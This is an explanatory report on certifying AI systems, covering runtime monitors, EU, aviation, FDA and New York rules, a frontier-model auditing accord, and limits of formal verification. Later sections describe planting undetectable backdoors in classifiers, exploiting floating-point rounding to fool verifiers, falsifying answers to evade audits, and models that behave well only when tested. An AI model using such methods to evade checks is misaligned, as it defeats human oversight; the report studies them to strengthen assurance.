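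In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) proposes adding monitors that enforce rules about sequences of actions and predict violations before they occur. He suggests that regulators may come to require such monitoring because nobody can fully verify a language model's internal workings. The paper presents a vision and reports no experiments. Meanwhile, frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

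### What still has to be certified

A good monitor is attractive mainly because it greatly reduces what a developer has to prove about the model. Hobbs and colleagues point out that proving the system safe does not become harder as the main controller becomes more complex. But the safety case depends on the monitor, its sensors and the backup. Supporters of Simplex want these parts to be simple enough to verify thoroughly.

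In the car, each part can fail separately. The backup might brake less strongly than the monitor assumes, for example on a wet road. The monitor might finish its calculation late, or the sensors might not detect the obstacle.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that even the backup need not be verified in advance. The backup proposes a complete plan for reaching safety, and the monitor checks it before the system relies on it. If the next plan fails the check, the system follows the last one that passed. In one case study, neural networks prevented collisions among groups of F-16s even though they sometimes gave unsafe commands. The check still has to be correct, including its model of how the aircraft move.

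Sensors are often the weakest part of a monitoring system. Suppose a learned controller proposes a dangerous action once every 100 hours, and a monitor misses one in 10,000 of these actions. If the misses are unrelated to the cause of the danger, a dangerous action gets through once in a million hours. But if 1% of the dangerous proposals occur because the camera has missed an obstacle, and the monitor uses the same camera, one gets through about every 10,000 hours.

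Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large AI models to interpret their surroundings. They acknowledge that perception errors carry over into the description of the world that the rest of the system relies on, so they want perception components to report when their output is uncertain, allowing the system to respond cautiously. This helps only if the components can detect when their output is uncertain.

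The main controller's quality still matters whenever the monitor is imperfect. If an update makes the controller propose dangerous actions ten times as often, ten times as many will get through. Hobbs and colleagues therefore reject the idea that a monitor removes the need for any confidence in the main controller. They also advise against adding a monitor where a simple controller would do, because the monitor brings more parts that can fail and more ways for an attacker to get in.

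Some systems also lack a safe action to fall back on. A car can usually stop, but the Waymo that stopped in a freeway lane created a new danger. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so designers may have it circle in a safe area, which works only until it runs out of fuel.

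## What must be certified by law?

Proofs, tests and monitors give a developer evidence, but legislators and regulators decide who must examine it and how much is enough. They often require the developer to follow a process, document it and choose suitable thresholds, but few demand a proof or a measured failure rate. The table compares five sets of rules.

| Rules | Who decides | Main evidence | Is a number fixed? | After an update |
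|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for loans and hiring | The developer | Its own documents and tests | No | New assessment after a substantial change |
| Aviation | A public authority | Safety analysis, records of the development process, tests | Yes for an aircraft's functions, no for software alone | The authority approves major changes |
| Medical devices in the United States | A public authority | Test results and documents | Separately for each device | New application, unless an approved plan covers the change |
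| Hiring tools in New York City | Nobody; an auditor only measures | Selection rates by sex and race | No | New audit every year |
| US accord on frontier models | An auditor hired by the developer | Checks of the developer's controls | No | Not specified |

New York's law concerns only a tool's behaviour but sets no standard for it. The American medical regulator comes closest to certifying behaviour against a threshold. Aviation authorities limit how often an aircraft's functions may fail but judge software largely by how its developers worked. The EU Act requires tests of behaviour but lets the developer decide what counts as passing, and the accord on frontier models mainly concerns process.

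### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) sets its strictest requirements for high-risk uses. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, lists examples of these uses, including credit scoring, software that sorts job applications, and safety components of products such as surgical robots. The provider of such a system, usually its developer, must complete a conformity assessment before selling or using it. This assessment is the legal procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements.

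Risk management must continue throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it sets itself in advance. Levy and Perl want a public authority to set these figures instead.

Training and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. They must also suit the place where the system will operate. An assessor could therefore object to the systems that TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors encountered, which were meant for all of Europe but relied on data from three countries.

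The provider must also record what it assumes the data measure. Under such a rule, the developers of the American care-management algorithm would have had to record that they were treating medical costs as a measure of need. That record would have made the assumption easier to challenge, but the Act has no rule about which label they should have used instead.

Providers must look for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but the Act does not specify a fairness measure. Checking for bias may require data on race or health, which EU privacy law protects. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, lets providers of high-risk systems use such data when other data would not be enough, under strict conditions on security and deletion. It gives the same permission to firms that use high-risk systems and to providers of other AI systems, but does not require them to look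 for bias.

A high-risk system must also have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and the provider must state its accuracy in the instructions for use. Where relevant, the system must withstand inputs that attackers design to cause mistakes. The Act gives no figures for these requirements. The provider of the Lending Club model could declare its 65.2% accuracy and argue that this was appropriate. It would not have to prove the model monotonic unless it had chosen monotonicity to control a risk.

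### Self-assessment and notified bodies

A lender can carry out the whole assessment itself. It checks its own quality management system and technical documents, signs a declaration that the AI system complies, and adds the CE mark found on products sold in Europe. The same procedure applies to hiring, education and most other uses on the Act's list. These systems are therefore not certified in the strict sense, which requires an outside body.

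The rules are stricter for biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces at a distance. Providers may assess these systems themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, the technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Otherwise they generally need an assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products.

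A notified body reviews the provider's documents and data, and runs its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's. If every other reasonable check has proved insufficient, it can request access to the trained model, including its parameters. The body would need the parameters to repeat a proof like those for the collision-avoidance networks. When a system fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again. A certificate for a biometric system lasts at most four years, but the provider can renew it.

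AI in a regulated product is usually assessed under the procedure for that product. For example, the assessment that medical device law requires for a device also covers the AI requirements. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards. The 2026 amendments keep this option for products containing high-risk AI if the manufacturer has also applied standards or official specifications covering all the AI requirements.

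Notified bodies need suitable expertise. Bodies that already assess products may temporarily assess the AI in them if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The amendments also introduce codes for different products and AI technologies, so that an authority can limit a body's approval to the kinds of system that body understands.

After a substantial modification, the provider must carry out a new conformity assessment. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. A provider can therefore avoid a new assessment for planned retraining by describing it in the first one. The provider must also monitor the system after sale. The 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan. The Commission must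 instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

### Missing standards and later dates

Harmonised standards matter because the Act is general. Once the EU has published a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, authorities assume that a system that follows the standard meets the requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity"). The standards could therefore specify tests for "appropriate" accuracy, or at least a procedure for choosing them.

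In 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed this deadline, and the first draft to reach public comment, on quality management, did so in October 2025. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the high-risk rules, citing the delay in standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

| Systems | Original date | Amended date |
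|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as credit scoring and hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

As of December 2026, a European lender therefore does not yet have to complete this assessment. Systems that reach the market before the relevant date may be exempt for longer. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a model by then, it can keep selling that model without further certification until the design changes significantly, when it must fully comply. This protects existing products from sudden costs, but it also gives providers a reason to delay improvements that would count as significant changes.

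### Aviation's numbers and levels

Aviation authorities, such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), must approve an aircraft's design before the aircraft can enter service. For large aeroplanes, engineers first classify each function by what would happen if it failed. The classification determines how rare the failure must be and how much work the software requires under DO-178C.

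| Worst effect of failure | Acceptable probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178C | What tests of the code must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Below 1 in a billion | A | 71 | Every condition that can change a decision, separately |
| Hazardous | Below 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| Major | Below 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | Every statement |
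| Minor | Below 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 | No requirement |
| No effect on safety | No limit | E | 0 | No requirement |

The probabilities come from official guidance and apply to the function as a whole. Engineers can use experience with similar parts to estimate how often a pump or sensor will break. They do not calculate a comparable figure for software, and meeting the level A objectives does not establish that a program fails less than once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli showed that testing could not establish this either. Authorities instead accept evidence that the developers worked rigorously, including records that link each requirement to the code and to the tests that check it.

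Those links and the coverage tests in the table reveal little about a neural network, because its behaviour depends on its weights. SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart in aviation, set out what a replacement standard would need in *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). They concluded that existing standards were not adequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems, according to Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*. The industry has a strong reason to find a replacement, because machine learning can do tasks that conventional engineering cannot readily do, such as seeing in poor visibility and predicting the best flight path (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025, *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*).

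Updates to a neural network are also harder to approve. A manufacturer needs the authority's approval for a major change to an aircraft. With ordinary software, engineers can trace requirements to code to work out which tests to repeat. Retraining can alter every weight in a network, so a correction for one kind of runway might affect how it recognises all the others.

### EASA's proposals

EASA's answer is learning assurance, which it set out most fully in a 2024 concept paper. The developer has to supply evidence at each stage of producing the network:

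1. Define the conditions in which the network will operate, such as altitudes, weather and types of runway.
2. Show that the data cover those conditions and have accurate labels.
3. Train the network, and give a measurable guarantee of how well it will perform on new inputs from those conditions.
4. Check that the network still behaves properly after conversion to run on the aircraft's computer.
5. Verify the data and the learning process independently.

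The first two stages do much of what written requirements do in ordinary software. Stage 3 concerns behaviour directly, but testing cannot rule out very rare failures. A network whose failure could be catastrophic would therefore need other protection, such as a verified backup.

The concept paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. It also requires the developer to freeze the network before approval. In November 2025 EASA published its first formal proposal for AI rules in aviation for comment. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to aircraft, but the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. This gives EASA a reason to restate those requirements in aviation terms.

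EASA has also studied whether proofs could serve as evidence. In a project with the aircraft equipment maker Collins Aerospace, published in 2023, researchers examined a network that uses recent measurements of a mechanical bearing's condition to estimate how long it will last. They used formal methods to check two types of specification. Stability specifications require that small changes in the measurements change the estimate by no more than a stated amount, and monotonicity specifications require that signs of greater wear do not lengthen the predicted life.

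The study concluded that formal methods could support several parts of learning assurance, though the size of the network limits what the tools can prove. These methods suit a bearing estimator unusually well because engineers can state in numbers what greater wear means, but they cannot do the same for what a runway looks like in a camera image.

The detailed industry standard, to be named ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, is still unfinished. The two organizations set up a joint committee to write it in 2019. In slides from August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish it in June 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting material, including an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, is due in June 2027. Even after publication, an authority will have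 to accept the standard as a way of meeting its rules before a manufacturer can use it for that purpose. In the meantime, authorities have to agree requirements for individual projects.

### Medical devices that change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most medical AI before sale. A manufacturer usually has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, so the older device's performance often serves as the threshold. For a new type of device, the manufacturer and the FDA can agree on a threshold in advance.

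IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images, went through this process in 2018. In the trial, Abràmoff and colleagues aimed for the system to detect at least 85% of patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and clear at least 82.5% of patients without it. Among 819 patients, it detected 87.2% of those with the disease and cleared 90.7% of those without it, and the FDA authorised the system. But the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial did not rule out a true sensitivity below the target.

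The FDA normally requires a new application for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This would make frequent retraining impractical. Since December 2022, American law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again. FDA guidance asks for three parts:

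- a description of the planned changes;
- a protocol that covers the new data, the retraining, the tests each version must pass, and how the update will reach users;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

The FDA illustrated the idea in a 2019 discussion paper with software that monitors intensive care patients' heartbeat, blood pressure and blood oxygen and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the software on new data to reduce false alarms without detecting fewer emergencies. If a new version does this and passes the agreed tests, the manufacturer can release it. If the manufacturer finds that the software can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead and wants to advertise this, the company must return to the FDA, because the original plan did not include prediction.

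Suppose the protocol tests each version on 300 independent recordings of emergencies and requires 95% confidence that it detects at least 90% of emergencies. A version that missed 20 would pass, because a system that misses 10% of emergencies would miss 20 or fewer only about 3% of the time. A version that missed 25 would fail, even though it detected 92% of the emergencies in the test.

The FDA thus approves both a device and a procedure for changing it. The procedure is only as reliable as its tests, and testing every update on the same 300 recordings would make those tests less reliable.

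### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has measured their results by sex and race within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit. An auditor does not count as independent if it helped develop, distribute or use the tool, or has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

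The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each category of applicant:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the category}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected category}}$$

Like demographic parity, this compares the shares of people selected and ignores who would have done the job well. In the city's official example, a tool selects 412 of 797 White applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%). The impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 divided by 51.7, or 0.84. The auditor must repeat the calculation for combinations of sex and race, three of which appear below.

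| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

In the example, only Native American women have a ratio below 0.8, the figure used in the four-fifths rule. If the tool had selected one more of them, their ratio would have risen to 0.90. The auditor may exclude them from the calculation because they make up less than 2% of the data, but must explain the exclusion and still report their number and selection rate.

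Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. In the city's second example, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and the auditor compares the share of each category that scores above the median. For Asian women the share is 3 of 12, compared with 12 of 16 for Hispanic men, which gives the women a ratio of 0.33. The employer could publish this result and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although applicants could still sue under other anti-discrimination laws.

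Comparing scores with the median can also miss disparities in who is actually selected. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the 20 highest scores all belong to men. The impact ratio is 1 for both groups, yet an employer who interviews only the top 20 will interview no women.

The law also does not require the auditor to check that a tool measures anything useful. Consumer Reports' *New Research* mentions an interview app that gave a reporter 6 out of 9 for her English although she had answered entirely in German. An app that scored applicants at random would tend to have impact ratios close to 1.

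The rules also require a new audit every year but have no provision for software updates. A vendor that retrained its tool a month after an audit could therefore argue that the audit remained valid for another 11 months.

Few employers have published audits. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes a search of 391 employers' websites that found audits on 18. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so an outsider cannot tell whether an employer without a published audit is violating the law or is exempt.

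New York City has done little to check whether employers comply with its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, summarises a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller. The city's enforcement agency had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Fines can reach $1,500 a day for repeated violations, but the agency relied on complaints to learn about violations. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their test calls never reached the agency. The agency agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

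### Auditors for frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind leading chatbots. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them and reduce serious risks, but it does not require a certificate before release. Developers can use an official code of practice to show how they comply, although the EU notes that following such a code does not mean they are legally presumed to comply.

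The United States relies on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it enters computer systems in unintended ways.
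2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the people responsible for the other three layers.

The auditor's main task is therefore to assess the company's controls. This could include testing a model, for example by checking whether a monitor detects a simulated break-in. But a company with working controls could still release a model with a high failure rate if its own standards permitted one.

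*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a December 2026 Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, gives the first deadlines. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls by 31 December 2026. It then has until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place. An auditor may therefore start work before the company has settled the standards for judging its controls.

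The companies also aim to have their board committees review compliance by the end of January, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). None of the published commitments sets a threshold for a model's behaviour. The accord leaves open making its measures law later. Until then, a company that ignores an auditor's findings breaks a promise that Trump called morally binding, but it does not violate any new regulation.

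The British government planned to improve the quality of auditors before requiring anyone to use them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 UK companies that offer AI assurance, which broadly means measuring and communicating whether AI systems are trustworthy. These companies contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent firms make up a small part of this market, but the department considers them especially important for companies that lack the skills to check their own systems.

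The roadmap focuses on the people who do this work. It proposes a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, which could later lead to professional certification. It also promises £11 million for new assurance methods. Even a qualified assessor would need access to the model and a specification to test it against. The Starmer government, which published the roadmap, left office in 2026, so the plans may change.

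## How can a system be certified and still do harm?

A certificate can be free of errors and still fail to describe the system people use. The proof may cover an idealised version of the program, its assumptions may leave out part of the world, or the developer may have shown the auditor a different model.

### Arithmetic that the proof leaves out

Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In single precision, a common 32-bit format, the next whole number that can be represented after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218. The sum 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 therefore comes to 0 when computed from left to right, but to 1 if the computer subtracts first. Graphics processors divide long sums into parts, and the order of addition can depend on the hardware, the software and the number of inputs in a batch.

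Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, turned this into an attack. They took a network that classifies handwritten digits and inserted units that compute sums of this kind. If a sum gives an unexpected result, the network misclassifies digits. On one graphics processor, an altered network classified 98.11% of the test digits correctly when it processed ten images at a time, and 0.11% when it processed one at a time.

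They then tested ten configurations of well-known verifiers on four altered networks. One network misbehaves when it runs at a different numerical precision from the verifier's, and all ten configurations missed it. The other three networks react to the order of addition. All ten configurations missed the hardest of these, six missed the middle one, and none missed the easiest. However, the hardest one never misbehaved in the eight environments the researchers tried.

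*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines whether this also happens by accident. The certifier it studies is formally verified and calculates without rounding. It works out how fast a network's scores can change as the image changes, and certifies an image if no permitted change could erase the top score's lead. Murray found false certificates for three ordinary networks, but only for changes of about two millionths or less, which are far too small to matter. For changes of the usual sizes, a search found no false certificates for test images.

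Murray then tampered with the networks by adding a huge constant to each unit in the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect at the output. The two practically cancel in exact arithmetic, but rounding leaves large errors. The tampered digit network kept an accuracy of 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. For a network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, at least 370 certificates, or 7.9%, were false. Rounding is therefore a small danger in a network trained in good faith, but a serious one if the developer wants to deceive the verifier.

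Murray solves this by calculating how far rounding could move the scores anywhere in the permitted range and requiring a correspondingly larger lead. The new certifier rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted, and it rejected few valid ones except on CIFAR-10. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but the program that applies it is unverified.

### Checkable proofs and fixed execution

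Verifiers also make mistakes of their own, as the 2026 competition showed, so it helps if a separate, simpler program can check their proofs. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the usual form, a tree that records every split the verifier made, with a list of multipliers at the end of each branch. Take the earlier network whose output $y$ is the absolute value of $x$, and the branch where $x$ is zero or more. A counterexample to $y \le 1$ would have to satisfy

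$$y - x \le 0, \qquad x \le 1, \qquad -y < -1$$

Multiplying each line by 1 and adding them gives $0 < 0$, so no counterexample exists in this branch. The checker only has to multiply and add, and the method in *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) does so with exact fractions. The main drawback is the size of the tree, which can grow exponentially with the number of units, according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025).

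A checked proof may still apply to the network computed in exact arithmetic rather than the one that runs. Szász and colleagues show that bound propagation covers the running network if it uses the same precision, rounding and order of addition as that network. These details therefore have to stay fixed. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that language models gave bit-for-bit identical results when the researchers kept the same processor model, software versions, number format and division of work between processors. Changing the batch size could still change the output.

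Other researchers rewrite the calculation itself. The method in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) makes the order of each sum depend only on the size of the problem, so a request gets the same answer on different processors and in any batch of up to 64. This kind of control can slow a system down. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes an early version from the company Thinking Machines Lab that gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs but did about 61.5% less work per second.

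A certificate that relies on fixed execution has to name the processor, software and number format as well as the weights. If the operator moves the network to a new processor, someone has to check that the certificate still applies.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Even a proof about the running program depends on assumptions about its surroundings. The braking certificate was correct on the wet road where the car hit the obstacle. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to make such assumptions an explicit part of every guarantee. Their design has three components:

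- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which of those effects are acceptable, ideally after public deliberation about risk;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

The world model can give a range of possible outcomes instead of an exact prediction. For the car, it could state that full braking reduces speed by between 4 and 8 metres per second every second. The verifier would then require the longer wet-road stopping distance everywhere, so the guarantee would cover both wet and dry roads. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation because it allows for everything that can happen and usually for some things that cannot. The guarantee would still fail on ice if braking reduced speed by only 1 metre per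 second every second.

Dalrymple and colleagues think that testing alone will not be enough for very capable systems. OpenAI had ChatGPT tested for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had better theory. Tests are also unreliable for a system that behaves well only when it recognises that it is being tested.

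### Objections and replies

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objects that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone now has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds argues that the time would be better spent asking directly what could go wrong. Other critics mention the lander that reached Mars in 2021. Its engineers formally checked the software for programming errors, but nobody proved that the craft would land safely.

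Supporters reply that a world model needs to be accurate but not exact, and that a runtime monitor can switch to a backup when observations contradict the model. They add that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that with this one engineers at least write them down. The reply is convincing for quantities engineers know how to bound, such as braking force, but weaker where nobody knows which quantities matter. A model that allows for enough possibilities to be safe may also allow for so many that no useful action can be certified.

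The two sides disagree most sharply about biology. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed requiring proof that the products of DNA synthesis machines are harmless. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Other critics note that in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and that predicting a virus's effects would require simulating a whole human body for years.

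Supporters answer that a much cruder test would be enough. A machine could refuse any sequence whose proteins might let a virus enter a human cell, even though this would also block some useful gene therapies. This is a far smaller task than simulating a body, but supporters admit that a full system of this kind is beyond current capabilities. The test would also miss other dangerous sequences, such as those that code for toxins.

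Hatfield-Dodds also thinks that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, has far too many weights for any verifier to check. Supporters largely agree, but they plan to verify what a large model produces instead of its weights. The model would propose a plan or a controller, and the verifier would check it before anyone used it, much as the black-box Simplex monitor checks a backup plan.

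This approach works only where someone can specify what an acceptable proposal is. Supporters concede that it is unpromising for chatbots, because language is too open-ended, and for problems that depend on what particular people will do. They recommend it for electricity grids, supply chains and similar systems. Critics complain that supporters cite the dangers of general AI to show that the work is important, but cite narrow, well-understood systems to show that it is feasible. The concession gives this complaint some force, though supporters can still argue that better-protected infrastructure would limit the damage a dangerous AI could do.

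A related plan is to have AI write verified software and tools instead of acting on its own. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea but doubts it can replace work on the safety of general AI. Ordinary software will not match machine learning at the tasks that suit it best. And anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and taking that action.

Some critics also expected AI to help substantially with this work only once it was superintelligent, while supporters expected useful assistants much sooner. The supporters' prediction has been more accurate for writing proofs. For example, Murray developed the machine-checked theory of rounding with Claude Code and ChatGPT, and personally reviewed the definitions and main statements. There is less evidence that AI can decide what a world model should contain.

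### A change of plan at ARIA

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded the largest test of these ideas, the Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed at first. ARIA originally planned to pay a team to develop specialised AI for building world models and proofs, but dropped this plan in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than Dalrymple expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA decided instead to expand the software tools that such models could use.

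In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, its current director, Ammann, adds a political reason. The programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper", but Ammann thinks timely international agreement has become less likely. ARIA has moved the £18 million meant for specialised AI into tools for modelling and proof, which it will apply first to cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure.

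ARIA is still pursuing mathematical guarantees, starting with software security, where they have worked before. An American military programme showed that verified software, including software on a helicopter, could withstand sustained attacks by professional testers. The world model for a firewall consists largely of other software, so the objections about biology and human behaviour hardly apply. A verified firewall would therefore provide little evidence about whether the approach can work for systems that deal with people.

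### From component to system

Engineers can divide the problem of certifying a machine, such as a car, among its components. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that attaches a contract to each component, stating what it guarantees if certain assumptions hold. The tool combines the contracts into a guarantee for the whole system and records whether each part of the argument depends on a proof, a test or an assumption.

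Vin and colleagues' main example is an emergency braking system with a radar, a laser and a camera. The system takes a distance reading from each and uses the middle one. The manufacturers guarantee that the radar is accurate if the car ahead is wide enough, and that the laser is accurate if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, at least two of the three readings are accurate, so the middle one must be accurate even if the camera's reading is wrong. Both conditions hold in 35% of the simulated situations. Vin and colleagues could prove the distance reading accurate in those situations and spend all their testing time on the other 65%.

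After eight hours of simulation, the combined method guaranteed with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of cases. Testing the system as a whole for the same time gave a lower bound of 91.55%, which the combined method passed within 15 minutes. The gain was smaller for a drone that had to fly along a wall, from 99.61% to 99.81%. The proofs for the car took significant time to write by hand, while Claude Code wrote those for the drone in a few minutes. A developer who retrains the camera network has to renew only the evidence that depends on it.

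These figures are far from what a real car needs, since 94.59% still allows about one failure in 18. They also depend on the sensor manufacturers' promises, an assumed braking performance and a simulator. Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality for future work.

### Backdoors that no test can find

A developer may also have hidden a backdoor in the network. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company could build in a backdoor and sell the key to it. A customer with the key could then get a loan approved by changing a few insignificant digits in the application, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

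Their main result is that a malicious trainer can add such a backdoor to any classifier. Without the key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers differ by querying them. The proof depends on the existence of secure digital signatures, as does most internet security. In effect, the altered classifier changes its answer only if the input carries a valid signature, which nobody can forge without the key. Random testing therefore gives the same results for both classifiers.

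For two simple types of model, including ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, they prove that even an auditor with all the weights and the training data cannot efficiently detect a backdoor. The trainer can plant the backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers that start the training, while following the prescribed method on the prescribed data. They leave open whether this is possible for other popular training methods.

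A sound verifier would never declare a backdoored network robust, and the theorem does not contradict this. But if a fast, sound verifier could often prove that honest networks of the same type are robust, its results could be used to distinguish them from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. A fast, sound verifier must therefore nearly always fail to prove robustness on such networks, even honest ones. An auditor can still insist on a network that comes with a proof, which is a reason to use certified training, but the proof would exclude backdoors only up to the size of change it covers.

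Goldwasser and colleagues consider other defences, each with a weakness. The company could prove that it ran the training correctly, with random numbers from a trusted source, but this takes a lot of computation and does not help if the bank also relies on the company to design the training. The bank could train the network a little further, but some backdoors survive this. It could also add random noise to each input, as in randomised smoothing, but it would need to know how large the secret changes can be.

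### Audits that a developer can mislead

A company does not need cryptography to deceive an auditor who can only send queries. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate how many answers it would have to change. Suppose an auditor measures the gap $d$ between two groups' approval rates and allows a gap of at most $\varepsilon$. If the smaller group has $n_{\min}$ members in the audit, changing one answer reduces the gap by at most $1/n_{\min}$. The company therefore has to change at least

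$$(d - \varepsilon)\, n_{\min}$$

answers. In an audit of 400 people, 200 from each group, hiding an excess of one percentage point takes only two changed answers. A lender with a gap of 10 points and a limit of 5 would need to change ten.

The auditor can include some cases whose true answers it already knows. If the lender changes ten of 400 answers and cannot recognise the known cases, an auditor who includes 20 of these cases would catch the lender about 40% of the time. If the lender changes only two answers, the chance is about 10%.

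Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for fraudulent advertisements in its public ad library, then repeatedly ran those searches itself and deleted what it found. The regulators' searches would then have made fraudulent advertisements on Meta look far rarer than they were.

The proposed remedy is to hide which answers the auditor will use. The company has to answer many more queries than the auditor needs, and a cryptographic method lets the auditor secretly retrieve a selection of the answers. To be confident of passing, the company must then falsify many more answers, which makes the company easier to catch.

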